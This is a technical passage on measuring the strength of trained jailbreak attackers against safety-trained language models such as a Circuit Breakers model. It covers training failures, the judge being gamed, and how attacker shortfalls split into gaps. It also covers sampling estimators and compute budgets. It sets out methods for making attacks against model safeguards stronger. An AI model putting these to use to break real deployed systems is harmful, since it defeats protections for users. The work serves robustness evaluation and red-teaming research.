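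$$\frac{ds}{dz} = s(1-s)$$

A policy-gradient method pushes z upward in proportion to this slope. The slope is 0.25 when s is 50% and about 0.001 when s is 0.1%, so the push is 250 times as strong on the easier request. When one set of weights is trained on both requests, the updates mostly improve success on the easier one. The average success rate rises quickly and then levels off, with some requests still at zero.

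IHO reduces this imbalance by choosing examples for each request separately. If 1% of the attacker's prompts score high enough on a request, that request provides two or three pairs per cycle, compared with at most about eight for an easy request. But if only one prompt in 1,000 scores high enough, there is a 77% chance that none of the 256 samples will, and the request then adds nothing to that cycle.

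The minimum score for a preferred example therefore matters a lot when the target is robust. Limbach and colleagues tested several minimums on ten requests, using pools of 2,048 prompts from the attacker before training. On the Circuit Breakers model, all ten requests had enough preferred examples at a minimum of 0.3, five at 0.5, and one at 0.7. On Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model, the numbers were ten, ten and five. A judge that answers only yes or no causes the same problem, because it scores partial successes as failures, and the attacker could have learned from them.

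The evaluator can detect starved requests by counting those that provided no training examples. The final IHO attackers seem to have largely avoided complete starvation. On seven of the eight targets, every training request drew at least one response that scored above 0.5, and on the eighth, 98% of requests did. Only 35% to 88% of requests, depending on the target, drew a response that scored above 0.8.

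A better starting point can also make a trained attacker more successful. Paulus and colleagues trained AdvPrompter from scratch against Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it succeeded on 18% of training requests with ten attempts. When they first fine-tuned it on strings found against Vicuna-13B, a weaker target, and then trained it as before, it succeeded on 48%. The target was the same both times, so the lower figure reflected poor training. An evaluator who had run only the first version would have concluded that Llama-2-7B-Chat was much more robust than it was.

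### Loss of variety

Attackers can also collapse onto a few patterns. Training them to maximize average harm does not prevent this, because the best strategy is to find the most effective prompt for each request and repeat it every time. However, evaluators usually report success after many attempts, where varied prompts help.

For example, suppose attacker A repeats one pattern that always works on half of the requests and never on the rest. Attacker B writes varied prompts, each with a 50% chance of working on any request. Both succeed on half of their attempts on average. After ten attempts per request, A has still broken 50% of requests, while B should have broken about 99.9%.

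Most training methods include something that counteracts collapse. IHO penalizes the attacker for moving too far from the original model. AdvPrompter trains on a stored collection of its most promising strings as well as the latest ones, which Paulus and colleagues say helps maintain diversity. Liao and Sun address collapse when the attacker generates its strings, using a sampling method that penalizes candidates for repeating each other.

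These measures can fail if the learning rate is too high. When Limbach and colleagues compared learning rates, the variety of tokens in the prompts dropped sharply at the highest rate, whatever the value of β. Their metric for attack strength was stable across much of the range they tested, so variety has to be checked separately.

One sign of collapse is that the success rate with one attempt keeps rising during training while the rate with 100 attempts stalls or falls. Another is a large share of near-duplicate prompts. Counting distinct words is not enough to detect collapse, because Limbach and colleagues found that token variety fell during IHO training while the prompts became more varied in meaning. Empty prompts were disappearing at the same time.

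Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the attacker's word choices more random, can restore some variety. Paulus and colleagues found that this works only up to a point, because at high temperatures the attacker drifts away from the attacks it has learned.

### Higher average harm, fewer successes

An attacker can improve on its training objective and still become worse on the measure the evaluator reports. This happened when Limbach and colleagues applied the IHO cycles to PAIR. PAIR normally leaves the attacker model's weights fixed, but they trained the attacker, Llama 3 8B.

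The PAIR attacker trained for three cycles, half as many as the diffusion attacker, with more cautious settings. PAIR's prompts are much longer and slower to generate, so three cycles took about as long as the full diffusion training, and there was less opportunity to tune the settings.

Training substantially raised the success rate on every target except the Circuit Breakers model, where it fell. Yet average harm on that model had gone up:

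| Circuit Breakers model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm, training requests | 0.073 | 0.313 |
| Average harm, held-out requests | 0.014 | 0.046 |
| Skewness of scores, training requests | 2.46 | 0.21 |
| Skewness of scores, held-out requests | 8.29 | 4.33 |

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. A high positive value here means most responses scored near zero and a few scored much higher. After training, the scores on the training requests were almost symmetric around their average of about 0.3, and the attacks scored below the 0.8 needed to count as a success.

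Average harm can rise while the success rate falls. For example, if seven responses in 100 score 1 and the rest score 0, average harm is 0.07 and some attempts succeed. If every response scores 0.3, average harm is more than four times as high, but no attempt succeeds.

Limbach and colleagues suspect that the attacker had learned to ask milder questions, which get a slightly harmful answer more often. In the library example, the attacker would ask which characters had a motive, and the chatbot would give a hint every time but never name the murderer.

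The training rule allows this, since a prompt that scores 0.35 can become a preferred example. On a target that rarely gives highly harmful responses, many of the examples may score this low. But the rule does not make the outcome inevitable, because the diffusion attacker reached 62% on the same target and training requests. The PAIR run might also have recovered with more cycles.

An evaluator could test this suspicion by having a judge read the attacker's prompts and decide whether a full answer to each would fulfil the original request. If a smaller share of prompts passes this test as training goes on, the attacker is drifting toward easier questions. Paulus and colleagues saw individual cases of such drift in AdvPrompter, where a suffix changed the meaning of the request and a keyword check still counted the harmless answer as a success.

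The trained attacker was also weak on held-out requests. Average harm rose by 0.240 on the training requests but by only 0.032 on the held-out ones, about an eighth as much. The relative gap is smaller (the averages grew about 4.3-fold and 3.3-fold) because the attacker started from a lower level on the held-out requests. Even after training, average harm on those requests remained very low.

An attacker may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, and repeated cycles can amplify those mistakes. Before choosing a judge for training, Limbach and colleagues found that one candidate counted empty responses as successful attacks and two others gave high scores to toxic gibberish. They trained with StrongREJECT, which avoided both errors, and then tested the attackers with a second judge, HarmBench.

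On held-out requests against the Circuit Breakers model, Inpainting's success rate was 25% and IHO's was 72% when scored by StrongREJECT. When scored by HarmBench, the rates were 50% and 60%. Part of the improvement may therefore be specific to the judge used in training, although the two judges use different scales. On a Llama 2 model with a different defense, the gains under the two judges were much closer, at 30 and 25 percentage points.

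### When to stop training

Stopping training too early produces a weak attacker and makes the target look safer than it is, while stopping too late risks overfitting and collapse. The evaluator should decide when to stop by using the measure they will report, such as success at 100 attempts with a threshold of 0.8, calculated on validation requests. In the PAIR experiment, an evaluator relying on average harm would have judged a run to be improving while its success rate was falling.

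The IHO paper describes its stopping rule inconsistently. In the main text, each cycle stops when the average score on a held-out set stops improving, but the pseudocode and the listed settings use new prompts for the training requests. Scores on those prompts can show that the attacker has stopped improving on the training requests, but not that it has stopped improving on others. The 40 test requests were not used for training or for choosing settings, so the results on them are still a fair test.

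An attacker trained against a robust target may improve slowly at first because few prompts provide a training signal. A rule that stops training after a short period without improvement may end the run before the attacker begins to succeed. The Go exploiter in the first section likewise became effective only after a longer, staged training schedule.

### Reporting the strongest of several attackers

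If an evaluator trains several attackers, the highest success rate among them gives the tightest lower bound on exploitability, apart from judge errors and chance. An average is suitable for comparing training methods, so Paulus and colleagues report the average of three runs for each method. But an average is a poor estimate of how often the strongest attacker could succeed. If three runs succeed on 20%, 25% and 60% of requests, their average is 35%, but the evaluator already has an attacker that succeeds on 60%.

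The attackers should differ in more than their random seed, because runs with the same starting model, judge and objective may all fail in the same way. It is useful to include an attacker trained on a different target. Limbach and colleagues trained one attacker directly on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind an undisclosed content filter, and another on the open model Qwen2.5-32B. Against GLM-5.3-Flash, the attacker trained on it succeeded on 85% of requests, and the attacker trained on Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 92.5%.

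The difference may be due to chance, since it would be only three requests if the test used the 40 held-out ones. Limbach and colleagues suggest that, early in training, the Qwen attacker had more to learn from because Qwen gave harmful responses more often. Either way, an evaluator who trained only on the actual target would have reported a lower figure.

Choosing the best of several attackers by their test scores also biases the reported score upward. Suppose three attackers each have a 50% chance of breaking any given request, independently of one another. On 40 requests, the highest of their three scores will average about 57% by luck alone. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the attacker on the validation requests and reporting its score on the test requests.

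Pooling the attackers can tighten the bound further. If one attacker breaks requests 1 to 30 out of 60 and another breaks requests 21 to 50, each succeeds on 50% of the requests, but together they succeed on 83%. The pool makes twice as many attempts, so the evaluator should compare it with a single attacker that gets the same total number of attempts.

The spread in success rates between training runs helps show whether to train more attackers. If several attackers reach similar rates on the validation requests, another run of the same kind will probably add little. If the rates vary widely, training is unreliable on that target, and the best attacker so far may still be far from the best the method can produce.

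## Where a trained attacker loses strength, and how to measure each loss

A trained attacker may succeed on few requests for several reasons. Its training method may miss strong attacks even when it has only one request to learn. One set of weights may have to serve too many requests. The attacker may not have seen the request in training, or it may have trained against a different target. An evaluator who knows how much strength the attacker loses for each reason also knows what to change. Researchers in variational inference, a branch of statistics, worked out how to separate two such losses, and their method also applies to attackers.

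### The two gaps in variational inference

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes the general form of the method AdvPrompter uses. Each problem has a context x, and solving it means finding the y that minimizes an objective f(y; x). In amortized optimization, a trained model predicts that y from x, which spreads the computation needed for optimizing over all the problems. In a jailbreak evaluation, x is the request and y is the attack prompt.

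According to Amos, models that predict a solution without evaluating the objective again tend to work best when the solution is predictable from the context and the contexts don't vary too much. These methods also usually rely on the solution changing smoothly with the context. That may not hold for attack prompts, since two similar requests may need quite different wording. However, an attacker needs to find only one working prompt, and there may be many.

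The term "amortization" entered optimization through variational inference. A variational autoencoder is a model that generates data, such as images, from hidden variables z. Given an image x, researchers want the distribution over values of z that could have produced it. They can rarely compute this distribution exactly, so they approximate it with a simpler one, q, such as a Gaussian with independent components. They can fit q to each image separately, or train a network that outputs a suitable q for any image. In one of Amos's examples, the network takes 0.4 milliseconds to output q for a batch of 1,024 images, while fitting q from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

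A better q gives a higher value of $\mathcal{L}[q]$, which is a lower bound on the log-probability of the image. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the shortfall in two:

$$\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q] = \underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

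Here q is the network's output and $q^*$ is the best distribution of the same kind for that one image. The approximation gap arises because even the best Gaussian may fit badly. The amortization gap arises because the network's Gaussian is worse than one fitted to the image alone.

To find $q^*$, Cremer and colleagues optimized the parameters of q from scratch for each image until the bound stopped improving. This was expensive, so they used samples of 1,000 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and 100 from a simplified version of CIFAR-10 (photographs). The gaps for a Gaussian q, in natural-log units, were:

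| Dataset | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10, simplified | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The amortization gap was the larger of the two gaps on the harder datasets, and Cremer and colleagues concluded that better inference would probably come from reducing it. A larger network reduced it from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. The gap sizes don't carry over to attackers, because an autoencoder trains its image generator together with the network and the generator partly adapts to the chosen kind of q, while a target model under test stays fixed.

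*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) recommends a richer family of distributions to reduce the approximation gap and further optimization on each data point to reduce the amortization gap.

Both gaps in the table were measured on training images, so they exclude any loss on new images. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) treats that loss as a separate problem and argues that a more expressive network can reduce the amortization gap on training data but generalize worse. For attackers, too, the loss from using one model for all requests should be measured separately from the loss on requests the model has not seen.

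### The same split for attackers

Suppose an evaluator fixes the requests, the permitted prompts, the judge, the threshold and the number of attempts N. Each of the following letters then stands for a success rate at N attempts, averaged over the same requests:

- **V** is the worst case, the rate that the strongest possible attacker would reach.
- **F** (focused) comes from attackers that each trained on one request alone.
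- **S** (seen) comes from a shared attacker whose training set included the request.
- **U** (unseen) comes from a shared attacker whose training set left the request out.
- **T** (transferred) comes from a shared attacker that also had not seen the request and trained against another target.

The total loss of the transferred attacker is then

$$V - T = (V-F) + (F-S) + (S-U) + (U-T)$$

| Term | Name | Source of the loss | Can an evaluator measure it? |
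|---|---|---|---|
| V − F | Approximation gap | The method misses stronger attacks even on a single request | No, because V is unknown |
| F − S | Amortization gap | One attacker serves many requests | Yes |
| S − U | Generalization gap | The attacker did not train on the request | Yes |
| U − T | Transfer gap | The attacker trained against another target | Yes |

Suppose F is 80%, S is 70%, U is 62% and T is 50%. An evaluator who ran only the transferred attacker would report 50%, which is at least 30 percentage points too low. Of those 30 points, 10 come from sharing, 8 from leaving the request out of training and 12 from using the wrong target, so training an attacker on the right target would recover the most.

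The equation holds for any five numbers, so it does not depend on how well the attackers trained. But the measured terms only add up if S and U are the same throughout, so an evaluator can't add F − S from one benchmark to S − U from another.

### The approximation gap

The approximation gap is broader for attackers than in variational inference. It includes strong prompts that the attacker cannot write and ones that it could write but training failed to find.

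Cremer and colleagues also had to estimate an unknown quantity, log p(x), and used the higher of two lower bounds. They checked one of these bounds against an upper bound on simulated data, and the lower and upper bounds agreed to within 0.1 units on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST models and 1 unit on CIFAR-10. Jailbreak evaluators have no upper bound on V other than 100%.

Other searches can give a lower bound on the approximation gap. If F is 80% and another search reaches 86% on the same requests with the same N, the gap is at least 6 points. If no other search does better than F, the gap could still be anywhere from 0 to 20 points.

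An evaluator can also test the training method on a small problem by allowing only a few thousand prompts and running all of them on the target. V is then known, apart from sampling error, and F shows how close the method comes to it. Timbers and colleagues used small games in the same way to test their exploiter. A good result does not prove that the method works as well with unrestricted prompts.

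### Why measured gaps can be negative

No attacker can truly do better than V. But the other three gaps can be negative even without measurement error, because training rarely finds the best attacker.

An attacker trained only on one hard request may never succeed, and so may have nothing to learn from. A shared attacker can learn a pattern from easier requests and apply it to the hard one, so S is higher than F. The approximation gap is then at least S − F, because V is at least S.

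Transfer can also help. When Limbach and colleagues attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, their Qwen-trained attacker did better than the one trained on GLM-5.3-Flash itself, a transfer gap of −7.5 points.

Evaluators should report negative gaps as they are. Setting them to zero would make the sum wrong and hide evidence that one of the attackers trained badly. Evaluators should also look at the gap on each request, because an average of zero could mean that sharing helped on half of the requests and hurt just as much on the other half.

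### Measuring the amortization gap

To measure F − S, the evaluator trains a separate attacker for each request and one shared attacker on all of them, using the same starting model, training method and judge.

The shared attacker and the single-request attacker should also have the same number of training prompts per request. In the IHO settings that Limbach and colleagues give, an attacker for one request writes 512 prompts per cycle, twice as many per request as the shared attacker. Comparing the two would mix the effect of sharing with the effect of having half as much data per request. Doubling the shared attacker's prompts would fix this.

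Training an attacker for every request takes a lot of compute, which is why Limbach and colleagues trained only one per target. An evaluator can use a sample of requests, as Cremer and colleagues did, for instance by training single-request attackers for 20 of 100 requests and comparing F and S on those 20. The sample must be random, because if the evaluator picks requests on which the shared attacker failed, some of those failures will be due to chance and F − S will look too large.

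Training a bigger attacker can help explain a large gap F − S. If the gap shrinks, the original attacker was probably too small to handle all the requests. If it doesn't, easy requests may be dominating the updates, as described in the previous section. The evaluator should also check U, since a bigger attacker may overfit more.

### Rotating requests to measure the generalization gap

The simplest way to estimate S − U is to train on one set of requests and test on another, but the result also depends on any difference in difficulty between the two sets. For example, against the Circuit Breakers version of Llama 3 8B, IHO succeeded on 62% of its training requests and 72% of the held-out ones, which would give a generalization gap of −10 points.

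Subtracting the difference for an attack that trained on neither set does not reliably correct this, because which set is harder can depend on the attack. In the same experiment, Best-of-N scored 5% on the training requests and 12% on the held-out ones, which would make the corrected gap −3 points. Inpainting scored 32% and 25%, which would make it −17 points.

Rotation avoids the problem by testing every request both ways. Suppose there are only two requests, A (easy) and B (hard). One attacker trains on A and another on B, and the evaluator tests both attackers on both requests:

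| | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker trained on A | 90% (seen) | 30% (unseen) |
| Attacker trained on B | 80% (unseen) | 50% (seen) |

The evaluator would estimate a gap of 90 − 30 = 60 points from the first attacker alone and 50 − 80 = −30 points from the second alone. With both, S is (90 + 50)/2 = 70% and U is (80 + 30)/2 = 55%, so the gap is 15 points. Each request's difficulty cancels out because the request counts once as seen and once as unseen.

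With more requests, the evaluator divides them into K groups of equal size and trains K attackers, each on all groups but one. Let $P_k(b)$ be the success rate on request b of the attacker that left out group k, and let g(b) be the group that contains b. Then

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b P_{g(b)}(b), \qquad S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne g(b)} P_k(b)$$

With 100 requests and five groups, each attacker trains on 80 requests. For each request, the unseen score comes from the one attacker that didn't train on it, and the seen score is the average of the other four. If one attacker is a few points stronger than the others on every request, that advantage also cancels in S − U, because each attacker has the same total weight in S as in U.

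Part of the difference could come from training set size if, to save work, one attacker is trained on all 100 requests for S and the rotated attackers are used only for U. The attacker for S would then have trained on more requests than the others.

The kind of generalization the gap measures depends on how the evaluator forms the groups. Random groups, like a single split, test the attacker only on familiar kinds of request. Leaving out a whole harm category each time will probably give a larger gap. JailbreakBench has ten categories, so this would take ten attackers. Near-duplicates must stay in the same group, or the attacker will in effect have trained on its test requests.

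One attacker produces many of the scores, so those scores shift together if its training happens to go well or badly. An error estimate that treats the requests as independent will therefore usually be too small. Repeating the rotation with new groups and random seeds shows how much the gap varies.

### Measuring the transfer gap

To measure U − T, the evaluator repeats the rotation with the same groups against a second target, then runs the resulting attackers on the original target. Every attacker is tested only on requests it did not train on, so the two sets of attackers differ only in their training target. If the transferred attackers had trained on the test requests, that advantage would hide part of the transfer gap.

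T depends on the choice of second target, so any report of a transfer gap should name that target. The gap can also differ between seen and unseen requests. Suppose an attacker trained on the right target scores 70% on seen requests and 62% on unseen ones, while an attacker trained on another target scores 65% and 50%. The transfer gap is then 5 points on seen requests and 12 on unseen ones. The equation above uses the gap on unseen requests, since both U and T refer to those. Measuring all four rates requires only extra test runs of the rotated attackers.

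### How the gaps change with the number of attempts

Every gap so far is for a fixed N, and its size can change greatly with N. Let $a_b$ be the chance that a single attempt on request b succeeds, with the attacker writing a new prompt for each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is $1-(1-a_b)^N$.

Suppose a shared attacker has $a_b = 0.1$ on half of the requests and $a_b = 0.001$ on the other half, while an attacker trained on any single request reaches 0.1 on that request.

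| Attempts per request | S, easy half | S, hard half | S, all requests | F | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% | 65% | 32 points |
| 50 | 99% | 5% | 52% | 99% | 47 points |
| 512 | 100% | 40% | 70% | 100% | 30 points |
| 5,000 | 100% | 99% | 99.7% | 100% | 0.3 points |

The attackers are the same in every row, yet the gap between them ranges from 0.3 to 47 points. The gap narrows when both kinds of attacker have so few attempts that they fail on most requests, or so many that they succeed on nearly all. An evaluator should therefore report each gap at several values of N, the number of attempts.

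The calculation has to use each request's own success chance. Using the average chance, which is 0.0505 in this example, gives 40% at ten attempts and nearly 100% at 512, but the true figures are 33% and 70%.

Published results show the same pattern. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes LIAR, a method that samples suffixes from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, without training it to attack. Averaged over six targets, LIAR succeeded on 33% of requests with one attempt and 60% with ten. If every request had a 33% chance per attempt on every target, ten attempts would have succeeded on 98%, so the chances must vary widely between requests, between targets or both.

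### Estimating the rates from stored attempts

The evaluator does not know $a_b$ and has to estimate the success rate from M stored attempts, of which $k_b$ succeeded. Limbach and colleagues point out that substituting $k_b/M$ for $a_b$ in the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. They instead use the exact finite-pool formula given for Best-of-N in the section on per-request search. It averages over all possible selections of N stored attempts, and each selection is a fair sample of N attempts, so the estimate is correct on average.

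The simpler estimate is biased because $1-(1-a)^N$ rises steeply at first and then flattens as $a$ grows. Overestimating $a$ therefore raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. By Jensen's inequality, the result is too low on average, even though the errors in $k_b/M$ average to zero.

The simpler estimate's bias is small when the pool is much larger than N but can be serious when the two are similar in size. For a request with $a_b = 0.001$ and M = N = 512, the true success rate is 40%. Over repeated experiments, the exact formula averages 40%, while the simpler estimate averages about 28%. The bias is negligible on easy requests in the same experiment, so it would distort a comparison between an attacker for which a request is easy and one for which it is hard.

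The exact formula can't correct for judge errors. Limbach and colleagues note that if a judge marks a fixed share of harmless responses as harmful, the measured success rate approaches 100% as the number of attempts N grows, whatever the attack. With an error rate of 0.1%, a target that never gives a harmful response would appear to fail on 40% of requests at 512 attempts. These errors raise both F and S, which can make the amortization gap look smaller than it is. Human graders should therefore check the successes on requests where only one or two attempts out of hundreds succeeded.

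### When more samples do not help

In the worked example, the shared attacker eventually breaks the hard requests, which make up half of the set. At $a_b = 0.001$, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of success on a hard request. If $a_b$ were zero, the overall success rate would never pass 50%.

With ten attempts, the two cases look almost identical: their overall rates are 33.1% and 32.6%. Even with 512 attempts, a request with $a_b = 0.001$ has a 60% chance of showing no success. If 5,000 attempts all fail, $a_b = 0.001$ is no longer plausible, since it would produce that result less than 1% of the time.

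Lüdke and colleagues note that no attack can work unless some successful prompt exists. If a trained attacker has zero chance of success on a request, then either no permitted prompt breaks the target, or such prompts exist but this attacker never writes them. A new search can succeed only in the second case. The evaluator can't tell which case applies from the attacker's failures, so the natural next step is to run a separate search on those requests. That search can start from scratch or from the attacker's prompts. Researchers call the latter semi-amortized optimization.

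Sampling settings can accidentally cause the second case. Beetham and colleagues restricted GPT-2 to the 50 most likely next tokens at each step, so any suffix that needs a token outside those 50 has zero probability of being sampled. Without that restriction, a language model gives almost every string some probability, but it may be so small that no practical number of samples would produce the string.

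The shape of the curve over N therefore helps identify the cause of a gap. If F − S shrinks as N grows, the shared attacker can write the right prompts but does so rarely, and more attempts will help. If the gap levels off well above zero, the shared attacker can probably no longer produce those prompts.

### A theoretical lower limit on the chance of success

Lüdke and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the chance that one sampled prompt works. They define this chance, α, slightly differently from $a_b$, as the probability that the attacker writes a prompt whose expected reward (here, expected harm) is at least τ. At τ = 0.5, a prompt that scores 1 in a tenth of responses and 0 otherwise would not count. If the target always gives the same response to a prompt, α and $a_b$ can differ only when a score is exactly at the threshold.

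The bound compares the attacker and the target with a common reference distribution of prompts and responses, such as the text that both models learned from. It makes two assumptions, which use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes:

- The attacker's distribution of prompts, given the desired response, is within $\varepsilon_1$ of the reference.
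- The target's distribution of responses to each prompt is within $\varepsilon_2$ of the reference.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a prompt's expected reward on the target differs from its reference value by at most $\varepsilon_2$. Every prompt with a reference value of at least $\tau + \varepsilon_2$ therefore reaches τ on the target. If the reference gives these prompts a total probability Q, the attacker gives them at least $Q - \varepsilon_1$. When this is not negative, it follows that

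$$\Pr(\text{at least one of } N \text{ prompts works}) \ge 1 - \bigl(1 - (Q - \varepsilon_1)\bigr)^N$$

For example, if Q is 5% and $\varepsilon_1$ is 4%, each sample has at least a 1% chance of succeeding, and 100 samples have at least a 63% chance of producing at least one success. But if successful prompts make up only 0.1% of the reference, $\varepsilon_1$ must be below 0.1% for the bound to guarantee anything. Nobody knows Q or $\varepsilon_1$ for a real target, so evaluators can't calculate the bound.

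It makes the case for transfer more precise, because any target close to the reference shares the same lower bound. Safety training moves a target away from the reference on harmful requests and leaves fewer prompts that work, so the attacker needs more samples.

The theory also predicts that attackers succeed more often when they model the reference better. Lüdke and colleagues compared three diffusion models and found that those trained on more text did better against the most robust targets. This is weak evidence that data alone made the difference, because there were only three models, and the one trained on the least text had also started as an ordinary left-to-right model.

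### How close is the best of N samples to an optimal attacker?

Beetham and colleagues offer a different kind of guarantee for LIAR, which draws N suffixes from an untrained model $\rho_0$ and keeps the one with the highest reward. Their theorem states that

$$\tilde\Delta \le \frac{1}{N-1}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*, \rho_0)$$

where $\rho^*$ is the optimal attacker and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. They interpret $\tilde\Delta$ as LIAR's shortfall from the optimal attacker, which would mean that the shortfall falls roughly in proportion to 1/N.

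The value of this guarantee depends on which optimum $\rho^*$ refers to. The paper first derives an attacker that maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from $\rho_0$, but just before the theorem it defines $\rho^*$ as the attacker that maximizes expected reward with no penalty. The unpenalized attacker is the relevant one for measuring exploitability, since a real opponent has no reason to stay close to GPT-2.

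A simple case shows that the bound can't hold for the plain difference in reward between LIAR and this attacker. Suppose that one suffix has a reward of 1, all others have 0, and $\rho_0$ writes that suffix with probability 0.001. The optimal attacker always writes it. With N = 100, LIAR finds it with probability $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 0.10, so the shortfall is about 0.90. The divergence is ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9, and dividing it by 99 gives a bound of about 0.07, which is far below the actual shortfall.

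The bound does not hold in general for the penalized optimum either. With a small enough penalty, that attacker also writes the winning suffix almost every time, which leads to the same contradiction. In this example, the inequality holds only if the penalty is strong enough to keep the "optimal" attacker's success rate below about 10%, roughly what LIAR already achieves.

The paper's main text does not define the tilde in $\tilde\Delta$, but the inequality is true if the shortfall refers to rank instead of reward. Let F(q) here be the share of $\rho_0$'s own samples that score no higher than suffix q. If rewards vary continuously, so that ties don't occur, the best of N samples follows a distribution proportional to $\rho_0 F^{N-1}$. This is also the distribution that maximizes

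$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim \rho}[\log F(q)] - \frac{1}{N-1}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho, \rho_0)$$

No other attacker, including $\rho^*$, can score higher on this objective. Since the divergence for the best of N samples is at least zero, the difference in average log F between $\rho^*$ and LIAR is at most $\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*, \rho_0)/(N-1)$, which matches the theorem.

Under this reading, the result guarantees that LIAR's suffix ranks high among those $\rho_0$ would write, but not that the suffix is harmful. In the example, the losing suffixes all have F = 0.999, so the shortfall in log F is about 0.0009, while the shortfall in success is 0.90.

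An evaluator who took the bound to be about success would stop sampling far too early. For a shortfall of 0.05 in the example, the bound gives about 140 samples, but LIAR would need about 3,000. If $\rho_0$ can't generate the winning suffix, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee for any number of samples.

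## Making the costs and the scores comparable

The previous section compared attackers that all make N attempts per request. But two attackers with the same N may have used very different amounts of computation beforehand, and an unreliable judge may inflate one attacker's score more than the other's. An evaluator therefore needs to count everything each attacker used and check the successes the judge reported.

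### What to count

| Cost | Per-request search | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Tuning the search | Tuning, training data, failed training runs |
| Optimization | Search steps on every request | Training, once |
| Target queries before the final attempts | Every prompt the search tries | Every prompt the attacker tries in training |
| Final attempts | N per request | N per request |
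| Judge calls | Feedback during the search, final scoring | Training rewards, final scoring |

These costs have no common unit. Computing the loss of one string takes a single pass through the target, while generating a response for the judge may take hundreds, one for each token. If the target has public weights, the evaluator can convert everything to GPU-hours. With a hosted model, the number of queries may be a tighter limit than compute. OpenAI suspended the account that Limbach and colleagues used for preliminary experiments, even though they had a research access grant for red-teaming.

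Writing the prompts often takes less time than running the target and the judge. When Limbach and colleagues timed Inpainting with 32-token prompts, the attacker took about 0.28 seconds per prompt on an A100 graphics processor. The whole attempt, including the target's response and the judge's score, took 1.1 to 1.3 seconds.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose training costs C, a search costs s per request, and the trained attacker's prompts cost g per request. The trained attacker is cheaper once the number of requests exceeds

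$$n = \frac{C}{s - g}$$

Paulus and colleagues (2024) trained AdvPrompter against 7B targets (models with about seven billion parameters) in an average of 16 hours and 12 minutes on two A100s. It then wrote a suffix in one or two seconds. Individual searches took 20.6 minutes with GCG and 22.9 minutes with AutoDAN, averaged over all targets. In elapsed time, training therefore took roughly as long as 47 GCG searches or 42 AutoDAN searches.

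Measuring cost in GPU-hours may change the break-even point. Training used 32.4 GPU-hours on two GPUs, but Paulus and colleagues list the search times without the number of GPUs. The break-even point stays the same if each search also ran on two GPUs, and doubles if each ran on one.

| Assumption | Break-even, in requests |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, 7B target | 42–47 |
| Elapsed time, 13B target (20 hours of training) | 53–58 |
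| GPU-hours, 7B target, one GPU per search | 85–94 |
| The same, with three training runs | 255–283 |
| GPU-hours, 7B target, two hours per search on one GPU | 16 |

The fourth row applies to an evaluator who trains three attackers and reports the strongest, since the evaluator pays to train all three. The last row uses Chao and colleagues' running time for GCG, which was nearly two hours. Because published search times differ this much, evaluators should time the search on their own hardware.

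Counting loss computations gives a figure in the same range. AdvPrompter's training search keeps four partial strings, tries 48 next tokens for each and builds strings of 30 tokens. This takes about 5,600 loss computations per request, so ten passes over 312 training requests take 17.5 million. A standard GCG search computes the loss for about 256,000 strings, so the training takes about as many loss computations as 68 GCG searches, ignoring GCG's gradient computations.

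Paulus and colleagues describe AdvPrompter as about 800 times faster than earlier methods, but that figure excludes training. Training adds more than nine minutes per request when spread over their 104 test requests. With training included, AdvPrompter is 2.2 to 2.4 times as fast as the per-request searches in elapsed time. If each search used one GPU, AdvPrompter is only 1.1 to 1.2 times as efficient in GPU-hours.

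They also argue that ten attempts take a search ten times as much compute as one, because it has to start again for each new string. That would lower the break-even point to four or five requests. But a GCG run produces many candidate strings along the way, and Liao and Sun showed that keeping them greatly raises the success rate. An evaluator can therefore take ten attempts from one run with little extra compute.

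All these figures are calculated as if the two methods were equally successful. If the trained attacker breaks fewer requests than per-request search, the evaluator saves money but gets a looser lower bound on exploitability.

### The budget behind IHO's results

Limbach and colleagues give every attack except standard PAIR a budget of 512 target responses per request. For IHO, that budget covers only the attempts after training. Training uses another 92,160 target responses (six cycles of 15,360 prompts), or 1,536 for each of the 60 training requests.

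Early-stopping checks could add another 358 responses per training request. Each check uses 512 responses, and the listed settings allow up to seven per cycle if the checks follow the 40-epoch checkpoint interval.

By the end of the test, IHO has therefore used at least 2,048 responses from the target model on each training request, four times the stated budget. The difference matters most on hard requests. An attack with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt breaks a request 40% of the time with 512 attempts and 87% of the time with 2,048. A fairer comparison on the training requests would give Inpainting and Best-of-N 2,048 attempts each.

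The GCG runs also used more than 512 responses per request. They sampled 50 at each of 500 steps, or 25,000 in total, but only the last 512 counted toward the score. A success in roughly the first 490 steps did not count unless the search repeated it at the end. Jailbreak-R1 also required training, which the 512-response budget excludes.

To reach 512 attempts with PAIR, Limbach and colleagues ran 512 conversations of one step each, so the attacker model never saw a response or revised a prompt. This version, which they call PAIR+, measures how often PAIR's first prompts succeed. Running 170 conversations of three steps each would have used 510 attempts and let the attacker revise its prompts.

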